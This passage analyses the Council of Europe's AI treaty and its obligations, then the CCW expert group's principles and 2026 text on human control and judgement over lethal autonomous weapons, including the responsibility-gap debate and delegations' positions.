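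But each state may define "substantially informed" and decide which systems affect human rights significantly enough for the duty to apply. Refusing someone a loan does not violate a human right unless, for instance, the lender discriminates. The drafters did mention creditworthiness, recruitment and social benefits as areas where AI could lead to violations, so a state that ignored credit scoring would be expected to explain why.

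Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. It does not mention human review, but the explanatory report suggests that safeguards should include review of a decision by people before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. These conditions closely resemble those the AI Act imposes on companies, but the report's conditions are advice to governments.

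The treaty's explanatory report describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, only in its comments on equality, as one way discrimination enters a system. It does not connect this bias to the review that Article 15 is supposed to guarantee, so it gives states no guidance on how to prevent reviewers from approving everything.

Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI. These include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and considering the views of people whose rights could be affected. States must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. The drafters advise banning only uses that pose an unacceptable risk and providing a way to reverse a ban. The AI Act, by contrast, itself bans a list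 of practices.

### Why the treaty binds states and not companies

As a treaty, the convention binds only its parties, so a customer cannot sue a bank for breaching it. States often agree in treaties to pass laws that bind companies, but here they compromised. Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's object and purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

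Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, whereas Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures. If both ratify, Norway will have to ensure safeguards when a bank's scoring software significantly affects someone's human rights. Ukraine might rely on a code of conduct for banks. Article 1 no longer lists autonomy among the treaty's aims, so it is less clear that Ukraine's measures would have to protect it, though human rights law would still protect it to some extent.

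Press reports during the negotiations named the United States as the main advocate of leaving companies out of the treaty. The official documents do not confirm this because, as Stoyanova notes, the plenary session documents do not show individual states' positions.

The treaty's application in other areas depends on who uses a system and why:

| Activity | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|
| A welfare office scores benefit claims | Covered |
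| A company scores the claims under contract with the office | Covered |
| A bank scores loan applicants | The state must address the risks but chooses how |
| Police look for a burglar | Covered |
| An intelligence service looks for spies | The state need not apply the treaty but must respect human rights law |
| An army selects targets | Outside the treaty |
| A laboratory develops a system that is not yet available for use | Outside, unless tests could interfere with human rights |

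The treaty excludes national defence, following the Council of Europe's statute. States may also exclude national security activities, but must still conduct them in line with international law and with respect for their democratic institutions. Police work on threats to public security remains covered unless national security interests are at stake. This leaves much the same uncertainty as under the AI Act.

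### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified it. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

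The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more signatories have to ratify. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably come from the 19 members outside the Union, 15 of which have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The other five signatories are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the last necessary ratification, so it could not be in force before April 2027 even if four states ratified in December 2026.

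The EU signed the treaty in September 2024, on the first day it was open for signature, but needed the European Parliament's consent to ratify it. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose title misleadingly suggests that the EU had not yet signed. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* (2026) dates the vote to 11 March 2026. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

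In its declaration on ratification, the EU undertook to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act, and noted that other EU laws may contribute. But if the treaty takes effect before December 2027, the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and on the parts of the Act that already apply, such as the bans, because it has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

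Under the law of treaties, a state that signs a treaty must not act in a way that would defeat its object and purpose while the state considers ratification, but it need not change its laws. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Council of Europe's AI treaty "expressive hard law", because it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments can present themselves as supporters of human rights in AI without immediately changing their rules.

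Portfolio gives two possible reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, consultations between ministries or new legislation, all of which take longer than signing. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the body of state representatives that will begin work once the treaty is in force. It cannot impose penalties, but its recommendations on interpreting the treaty could gradually create expectations that governments find hard to ignore.

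### The dispute over general duties

In March 2024, before the states had finished the treaty, the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office had been part of the EU's delegation, warned that its provisions were so general and declaratory that states would apply it differently. In April the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee welcomed the draft and considered legal regulation necessary. Its rapporteur's report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), also set out criticisms from various groups and the committee's own proposals for improvement.

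Stoyanova compares the published drafts and concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection, notably by regulating private companies only indirectly. She also points out that the treaty has no equivalent of Article 9 of Convention 108+, which limits solely automated decisions. If a welfare office's software denies someone benefits, the treaty therefore gives that person no right to have a human decide. The drafters intended to help states apply existing human rights and obligations, not to create new ones.

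Defenders see the flexibility as useful. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Without that freedom, countries with legal systems as different as Japan's, Uruguay's and the United Kingdom's might not have signed the same text. European Interest describes the treaty as a global baseline and EU law as a higher standard within the Union.

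Stoyanova defends the treaty on more legal grounds, arguing that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, because states have to read them together with human rights law. The treaty also has no equivalent of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so its risk management duty could extend to fraud detection software, which that list leaves out.

The treaty's duties are broad, but that does not answer the objection that each government largely judges its own compliance. A government that thinks its existing complaints procedure is good enough can report this to the Conference of the Parties, whose recommendations are not binding. The treaty does require an independent domestic body with the powers and resources needed to oversee compliance. That body might be stricter, but states can designate an existing one.

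The general principles could have a stronger effect through the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the 46 member states. The Court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects that it could use the AI treaty's principles in the same way. In *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), the Court held that it may take account of treaties that the state in question has not ratified. It could therefore rely on Article 7 in a case about a welfare algorithm even if the treaty never entered into force. The government would no doubt reply that the drafters did not want to create new obligations.

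## The weapons expert group's principles, 2014 to 2023

The AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both leave out military uses of AI, so neither governs an algorithm's part in a decision to kill someone. Governments have discussed that subject in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One of them is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, an argument that runs through much of the debate.

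### How the talks began

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in December 2016 set up the expert group, which any party to the convention may join.

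When the parties renew the group's mandate, they require it to work by consensus, as in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). The parties themselves have worked this way since they negotiated the convention in 1980, mainly because a rule on weapons achieves little if the states that build them stay outside it. In 1996 they could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one outside the convention the next year. More than 160 states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

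The group works by consensus. *Resume CCW GGE LAWS 2019 I* (Ethics and Technology, 2019) reports that 28 states supported a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons in 2019, most of them without large armed forces, while the militarily important states showed little urgency. *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 8* (2019), published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, complained that a handful of states could obstruct almost everything and that the results were the "lowest common denominator". That describes the method fairly, but consensus also means that the principles have the agreement of both states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new rules at all.

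### The eleven principles

The group agreed on ten principles in 2018 and added one, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The parties endorsed all eleven that November "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no government gave up its position by accepting them. Seven of them concern the law in general, the technology and the forum:

- **(a)** The law of armed conflict continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including lethal autonomous ones.
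- **(e)** States that develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- **(f)** They should consider safeguards against hacking, and the risks that the weapon will spread or that terrorists will get hold of it.
- **(g)** Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- **(h)** States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
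- **(j)** Measures under the convention should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- **(k)** The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

Principles (h) and (j) suited governments that expect benefits from autonomy. The word "an" in (k) leaves room for states to negotiate elsewhere as well.

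The other four principles concern people. Under principle (b), people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle, so it applies to designers and testers as well as soldiers.

Principle (c), the only one from 2019, is that interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. This interaction "may take various forms" and happen at various stages of the weapon's life. How much a weapon needs depends on factors such as the operational context and the capabilities of the whole system. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea might therefore need less than a drone that looks for vehicles in a town.

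Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The chain would run from the soldier who launches the weapon, through the officer who orders the launch, to the general who approves the conditions for its use.

This sounds like the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. That doctrine does not fit a weapon well, because a drone cannot commit a crime for its commander to prevent or punish. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against stretching legal terms such as "commander" and "command responsibility" beyond their meaning in international criminal law. It seems better to read the principle as requiring that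 somebody with authority over the weapon be identifiable at each stage, and to judge that person by what they themselves did.

Under principle (i), states should not anthropomorphise these technologies when they write policy. An official who writes that a drone "decided" to fire, or that it "complies" with the law, treats the drone as a kind of soldier, which makes it easier to blame the drone. The principle also counts against the campaigners' phrase "killer robots", which has the same effect. The principle is hard to follow because the word "autonomous" itself describes a machine by analogy with a person.

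The principles create no legal duties. France and Germany presented them as a political declaration through their "Alliance for Multilateralism", according to Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group. But the same November meeting could not agree to start formal work on a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported.

### What follows from accountability

The argument in principle (b) needs a premise that the principle leaves out. Written in full, it would run as follows:

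1. Whenever someone uses a weapon, somebody must be accountable for the consequences.
2. A machine cannot be accountable.
3. So people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

The second step is more convincing for punishment than for compensation. A legislator could set up a fund to pay for a weapon's mistakes, as the European Parliament once considered for robots, but imprisoning a drone would not punish it. The third step goes slightly too far, because states can be accountable too. The group confirmed in 2022 that a state bears international responsibility for its wrongful acts, including those involving these weapons.

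The larger difficulty is that "responsibility" can mean either having to answer for a decision or having the job of making it. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, notes that the principles define neither responsibility nor accountability and seem to use the words interchangeably. If responsibility means answering for a decision, the conclusion follows but is modest. It does not follow if responsibility means making the decision, because people and institutions can answer for decisions they did not make themselves, as a bank can for refusals its software issued overnight.

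A commander might launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. She limits it to radar stations, an area ten kilometres across and a two-hour flight. Seventy minutes later it destroys a radar. Nobody approved that particular strike, but she decided to use the weapon and must answer for it, so her use of it satisfies principle (b). Principle (c) supports the same conclusion, since it allows human-machine interaction at various stages of a weapon's life. Liivoja thinks the principles help to dispel the idea that human involvement mainly means a "real-time trigger-puller".

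*Humanity in War*, an article in a military ethics journal, makes the related point that a person is always involved, because somebody has to activate even a fully autonomous system. But if activation were enough to satisfy principle (b), the principle would exclude almost nothing and would allow even a weapon that searched a whole country for a month.

The month-long search is objectionable because circumstances can change after the commander assesses the strike. At six o'clock, she weighed the radar's military value against the expected harm to civilians. If a family stops its car beside the radar at seven, her assessment no longer matches the facts. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the less her assessment applies to the resulting strike. The ICRC (2019) insisted on this point, asking that combatants remain able to make context-specific judgements. The case for tighter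 human involvement therefore rests mainly on the rules about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and only partly on accountability.

Some governments want more than the principles require. In March 2023 Peru rejected weapons that "shoot on their own", and Ireland told the group that "ceding control to algorithms is not an option", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 2*.

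### The responsibility gap

In the radar example, the commander is accountable because she knew roughly what the weapon would do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns from experience and nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*.

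Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. He considered three candidates for the blame:

- **The programmers.** If they warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. And the more the aircraft makes its own choices, the less those choices are the programmers'.
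- **The commander.** She ordered the mission but not this attack, and could neither foresee nor prevent it. Blaming her would be unfair for the same reason.
- **The machine.** Punishment requires someone who can suffer it, and the aircraft cannot.

Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because nobody could fairly answer for the deaths they cause. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them fully but are not responsible enough to take the blame themselves.

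One reply is that the commander deserves blame for an earlier decision, because she was reckless if she knew that the aircraft might attack people who had surrendered and sent it anyway. The lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a person who unlawfully launches an autonomous weapon remains liable even without control over the particular strike. Marcus Schulzke argued in the same year that responsibility can be divided among everyone in the chain of command. This is close to the reasoning behind principle (d).

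The reply works better in ethics than in criminal law. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers dispute how far recklessness is enough for war crimes. A commander who acted recklessly might therefore deserve blame but escape conviction. Her state would have to pay compensation whatever she intended or knew, but that would not punish her personally.

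In 2016 Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected Sparrow's premise, comparing weapons with bridges. Engineers and regulators set a tolerable failure rate for bridges, and if a bridge that meets the standard collapses, people may have died without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that an army may use autonomous weapons if these put people at no greater risk than human soldiers would, and that those who set and check the standard are responsible for whether the weapons meet it.

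The comparison has a weakness, since people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians under attack gain nothing from the weapon. But human soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, so if blameless deaths ruled out a weapon, they would also rule out artillery.

The gap also depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. Sparrow was writing about machines that choose for reasons of their own, which a radar-seeking munition does not do. Learning systems are harder cases. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems* gives several reasons why errors are unavoidable, including faulty software, enemy interference and the confusion of war, and warns that these errors could create an unacceptable responsibility gap. An army can narrow the gap by using only weapons whose effects its commanders can predict,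 which is also what the ICRC asks for.

Some would object to a strike by an autonomous weapon even if someone could always answer for it. The German research institute SWP argues in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine reduces a person to a data point when it selects them as a target, and that this violates their dignity however accurate the machine is. This argument comes closer than the argument from accountability to requiring a human decision for each person killed. It also applies more widely than many of its supporters would like, because a gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it either.

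### Control or judgement

The group Article 36 is named after the rule on reviewing new weapons in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. In 2013 it criticised British policy on autonomous weapons and asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a computer signals. The group later said such control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the target and surroundings, the ability for people to exercise judgement and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

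Delegations took up the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first informal meeting in 2014. Kgomosotho describes how it began as a specialist idea in civil society and became a central term that many states and UN bodies adopted and other states sharply disputed. The European Parliament based its 2018 definition of autonomous weapons on the phrase.

The United States uses different words. A Defense Department directive, dating from 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. In 2018 the US delegation told the expert group that what matters is whether a machine carries out the intentions of the people who use it, and that autonomous functions can help with that.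 A guided missile, for example, may hit its intended target more reliably than a shell aimed by hand.

In the radar case, the commander exercised judgement at six o'clock, but it is less clear whether she had control at ten past seven. If control means being able to call off the strike when the family's car appears, she needed a video link and someone watching it. If judgement is enough, she needed to have reasonably expected at six that no civilians would be there. The American wording thus fits weapons that work without a radio connection, which armies want because enemies jam radio signals.

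The difference between human control and human judgement is smaller than the dispute suggests, because control can also consist of limits that a commander sets in advance. Judgement is also not always the weaker demand. A drone pilot who steers a weapon until impact has complete control of it, but he exercises hardly any judgement if all he knows about the target is that software has labelled it hostile.

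The choice of adjective matters as much as the choice of noun. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, so a government could decide that very little judgement is appropriate for a particular weapon. This flexibility can be useful, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. "Meaningful" implies some minimum without stating it. By 2025 Article 36 was calling its own phrase an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Liivoja doubts that a general formula can do much more than require as much control and judgement as people need to meet their legal obligations.

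### From the principles to the 2023 report

After 2019 the group tried to make the principles more precise, with uneven results. The first three rows of the table below follow Digital Watch's accounts of the talks.

| Text | What it contains about people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 2019 | Human judgement is essential to ensure that use of these weapons is lawful | Group adopted it |
| Chair's summary of the 2020–21 talks | The law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines"; a commander or operator exercises judgement over the operational context | Group did not agree on it |
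| Report of 2022 | Humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must comply with the law | Group adopted it |
| Report of 2023 | States need to retain control over these weapons to comply with the law | Group adopted it; the parties took note |

The 2023 report omits the sentence about machines. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021) lists it among the elements that the group considered as a possible basis for consensus, but no text that the parties endorsed between 2019 and 2023 contained it. The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, 2025), includes it again.

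Governments that want few restrictions can use the sentence to argue that, if the law binds only people, a machine never has to judge whether an attack is proportionate, and it is enough that the commander who uses it can. Governments that want strict rules can use the same sentence to reply that the commander cannot judge this without knowing where, when and against what the machine will strike.

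The group adopted its 2023 report after Russia insisted on excluding observers from the room on the last day, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023) gives as a main conclusion that states must not use these weapons if they cannot do so in compliance with the law of armed conflict. States need to retain control over the weapons to comply with that law, but the sentence on control does not contain the word "human". Where necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of the operation, and train the operators. The commander in the radar example did all of this except the training.

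By then, many governments and the Council of Europe's Assembly favoured a two-tier approach of bans and restrictions. The report does not use the term, but its rule against weapons that cannot comply with the law resembles the first tier, and its limits on targets, time and area resemble the second.

Both tiers are weak. Article 36 calls the first circular, because it forbids only what the law already forbids. A real first tier would identify the banned weapons by some feature, such as the absence of human control or the targeting of people. The limits in the second tier apply only "where necessary", and each state decides when that is. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 3* (2023) objects that the advice to limit targets ignores the widely supported call to ban weapons that target human beings. It also objects that a state whose own review finds a weapon unlawful is merely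 encouraged to share good practice. The second objection seems overstated, since the state would still have to obey the law that made the weapon unlawful.

Two papers from the 2023 session show how far apart governments were. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed draft articles with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" the existing law of armed conflict. Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other states proposed a new binding protocol to the convention.

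The parties endorsed the principles in 2019, but in November 2023 they only took note of the group's report. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023) records that they could not even agree to confirm their rules of procedure. They did give the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", preferably before the end of 2025. Supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as a protocol and opponents as a declaration, and the group still had to decide by consensus.

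## The weapons expert group's 2026 text and the November review conference

The expert group met formally for 30 days to work on the elements that the CCW's parties had requested, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. From 16 to 21 November the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on this basis. They agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years, but did not agree that it would be binding.

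In the last week before the report, delegations argued at length about where to put the word "human" in a phrase about control and judgement. Its position affects what the phrase would require of an officer about to switch on an automatic weapon.

### The phrase in successive drafts

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions from November 2024 to September 2025 alone. The wording on people changed as follows:

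| Draft | Wording | Role in the text |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | A ban on weapons that operate without it |
| December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "Needed" to ensure that use complies with international law |
| July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Still a requirement, with a note that it does not mean constant direct control |
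| September 2026 | Control and human judgement | Still a requirement, with a description of how people exercise it |

The November 2024 draft, which Digital Watch describes, was the strictest because it would have made a weapon illegal solely for lacking enough human control. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is narrower. It bans weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of armed conflict, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Human judgement and control became something that states "should" ensure.

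"Context-appropriate" looks like a compromise between the campaigners' "meaningful" and the American "appropriate", but it did not settle how much human involvement a given context calls for. Reaching Critical Will reported that in June 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the law always requires human judgement and control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise them "in a more indirect manner", for instance beforehand. Delegations were still debating the term's meaning at the group's September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

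Acheson (2026) explains in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair then moved the phrase from the part of the draft on general law to the part on prohibitions and requirements. By July 2026 the note about constant direct control had replaced the word "meaningful" in the draft. Norway considered the note an important clarification. Some civil society groups were less pleased, and on 1 September two of them held a side event in Geneva on the move away from "meaningful".

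The position of "human" mattered more than the order of the two nouns. "Control" came before "judgement" in 2024 and again in September 2026, so their order cannot have been the whole problem. In "human control and judgement", most readers would apply "human" to both nouns. In "control and human judgement", it applies only to judgement, so the control might consist of a limit in the software or a government's general authority over its army.

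### What the group adopted

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. On the last evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official date is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended early on 5 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group takes no votes, so 128 is the number of parties to the convention.

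The report's elements create no legal duties. France reminded the other delegations on 3 September that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and were compiling material for a possible instrument.

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons in question, which in the wording of the December draft "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Before the group adopted its final version, the chair stated for the record that the paragraph refers to what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode falls under the description even if its makers expected a crew to fire it by hand.

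The chair also clarified that the description still applies if people give the weapon a category of target, such as enemy tanks, and leave it to pick out individual tanks. It apparently does not apply if they have themselves identified a specific group, such as one particular formation. The December draft also includes weapons that damage objects without killing anyone, despite the word "lethal".

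In den Bosch summarised the rest at preparatory talks the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The central requirement is human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The report specifies how people exercise both and lists measures that help them do so.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, sets out the measures in the July draft:

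- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Limits apply to its scale of operation, types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- Only a person can change its targets and the parameters of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

The delegations edited this list heavily in the last week. Türkiye accepted the rule on mission parameters on the understanding that a weapon may still act on its own, for example to navigate or protect itself, within parameters that a person has authorised.

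The December draft advised states to carry out legal reviews of new weapons and of later changes that significantly affect how the weapons find and attack targets. In the final days, the wording became firmer, although the duty it described became weaker. According to Türkiye, the paragraph on legal reviews contained the word "must", but Türkiye took this to apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol that requires such reviews.

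On accountability, the December draft improves on the 2019 principles, which did not specify who remains responsible. It names states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and makes them responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons. This wording suggests that responsibility means answering for a decision, which the 2019 principle left unclear. The draft also calls for training, interfaces that people can understand, and internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. In the 3 September revision, the chair shortened one paragraph, probably the one on investigations, so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. He says the adopted report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability.

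### An air defence battery

Singapore's delegate gave an example that tests all these formulas. He argued that threats can reach an air defence system within seconds, too fast for anyone to grasp the situation and intervene meaningfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session, records his objection and most of the replies.

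Suppose an officer commands a battery that protects a power station. At noon she checks that no civilian flights are due and switches the battery to automatic for four hours. It may fire at anything within 15 kilometres that approaches at more than 200 metres a second. At ten past two a missile enters the zone at 600 metres a second. The missile would reach the station in 25 seconds, and the battery has to fire within the first ten, which it does without anyone approving the shot.

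At three o'clock an air traffic controller calls the officer. An airliner with a burning engine has changed course and will enter the zone in six minutes, flying fast enough for the battery to treat it as a target.

The dispute in Geneva was about which wording would permit the shot at 2:10 without a person's approval and still oblige the officer to act at 3:00. Hardly anyone wanted a person to approve that shot.

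Ireland had proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway took it to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, the person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. During the missile's 25-second approach, the law requires no new judgement from the officer, because she already made one at noon. At three o'clock the law does require a new judgement, so the battery needs an off switch that works within six minutes.

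Norway's reading seems right, and it removes most of Singapore's difficulty. But it does not help if the airliner appears without warning and the officer has seconds to react. Her responsibility then depends on whether she took enough care at noon, for instance by choosing a smaller zone or a higher speed limit. Singapore was right that the legal test is what she could have expected and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested inserting the word "reasonably" to make this clear.

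The chair had instead proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined, based on the anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with the law. Norway objected that a single determination before activation could then be enough. The 1977 protocol requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and Norway argued that this means reassessing when circumstances change.

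Pakistan developed the objection, arguing that under the chair's sentence a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon will behave lawfully, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which concerns how a person behaves, from capacity, which is what a person is able to do. An officer who immediately answers the phone and looks for a way to stop the battery shows care, but she lacks the capacity to stop it if it has no off switch.

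Israel criticised the same sentence for demanding too much. It argued that the law of armed conflict prescribes a result and does not require a person to make a determination for each use. It wanted the text to require only that the use of the weapon comply with the law. Under that version, the officer could skip her check at noon and still meet the requirement if no airliner happened to come.

Israel's argument works for rules that resemble a speed limit. It is weaker for proportionality, which depends on the harm and advantage the attacker expects. As the United Kingdom pointed out, the 1977 protocol requires judgements about expected effects, and a battery running alone has no expectations in the relevant sense. Israel is not a party to the protocol, but it accepted that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply.

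### Why the order of the words mattered

Israel had long objected to "human judgement and control" as a single concept. It accepted that other readings were possible but thought the phrase strongly suggested that a person must control the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, so an officer's work may be complete once she has activated the weapon.

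The United Kingdom supported the new order for a more elaborate reason. It described a sequence that starts with the law and then moves to the legal agent the law addresses, here the officer and her state. The agent judges what the law requires, and measures of control carry out that judgement. Some of these measures apply to the battery, such as the 15-kilometre limit, and others apply to people, such as a rule that two officers must check the flight schedule. Since control includes how a state governs its armed forces, the British delegation thought it too narrow to speak only of human control over the weapon.

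Britain argues that a looser formula is justified because the law applies to people and not machines. The same premise could equally support a stricter formula, because an officer who cannot stop the battery at three cannot do what the law requires of her.

Pakistan considered the new order misleading. It argued that only people could set the area, duration and types of target, and that a text with "human" only before "judgement" could be read to mean that a machine might control itself. Pakistan also argued that judgement should come first because it determines what control has to achieve. A joint statement by the African states had made this point, and Japan agreed with it but still supported the new order. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the next sentence of the text made clear that human beings exercise the control.

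The ICRC cared less about the order than about what people must control. In its view, the law requires them to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means that they can anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It does not necessarily require them to control the weapon itself directly. An officer who has chosen a zone over open water controls the effects of debris from a destroyed missile without touching the battery again, but a soldier who steers every interceptor by hand does not control them if he doesn't know there is a school underneath.

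Norway argued most fully for "human control". It feared that armies' growing ability to hand tasks to machines would reduce the role of people in the use of force. It wanted the phrase as a reminder that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and be able to apply their conclusions to the weapon. But it accepted the reversed order, provided the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance.

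The phrase "control and human judgement" prevailed. On the last day, Türkiye declared that the references to it establish no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It added that its consent did not mean that the wording reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined. If Türkiye is right, the report did not change the officer's duties.

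That is hard to dispute legally, because the report cannot create duties. But a court or another government could cite it as evidence of what states think existing law requires, and a text that so many states accepted might carry some weight. Türkiye was presumably trying to prevent this.

### Requirements or examples

Delegations also disagreed about the list of measures. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details vary. It pointed out that the text was already undemanding, since it set no maximum area or duration and required only that users be able to limit the weapon, not that they always do so. Bangladesh warned that words such as "can" and "include" could turn safeguards into options.

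Israel, South Korea and the United States saw the list as a set of tools from which a state chooses according to the circumstances. Israel wanted the opening line to introduce measures that states "can" take "where appropriate". Canada did not see the measures as cumulative obligations either.

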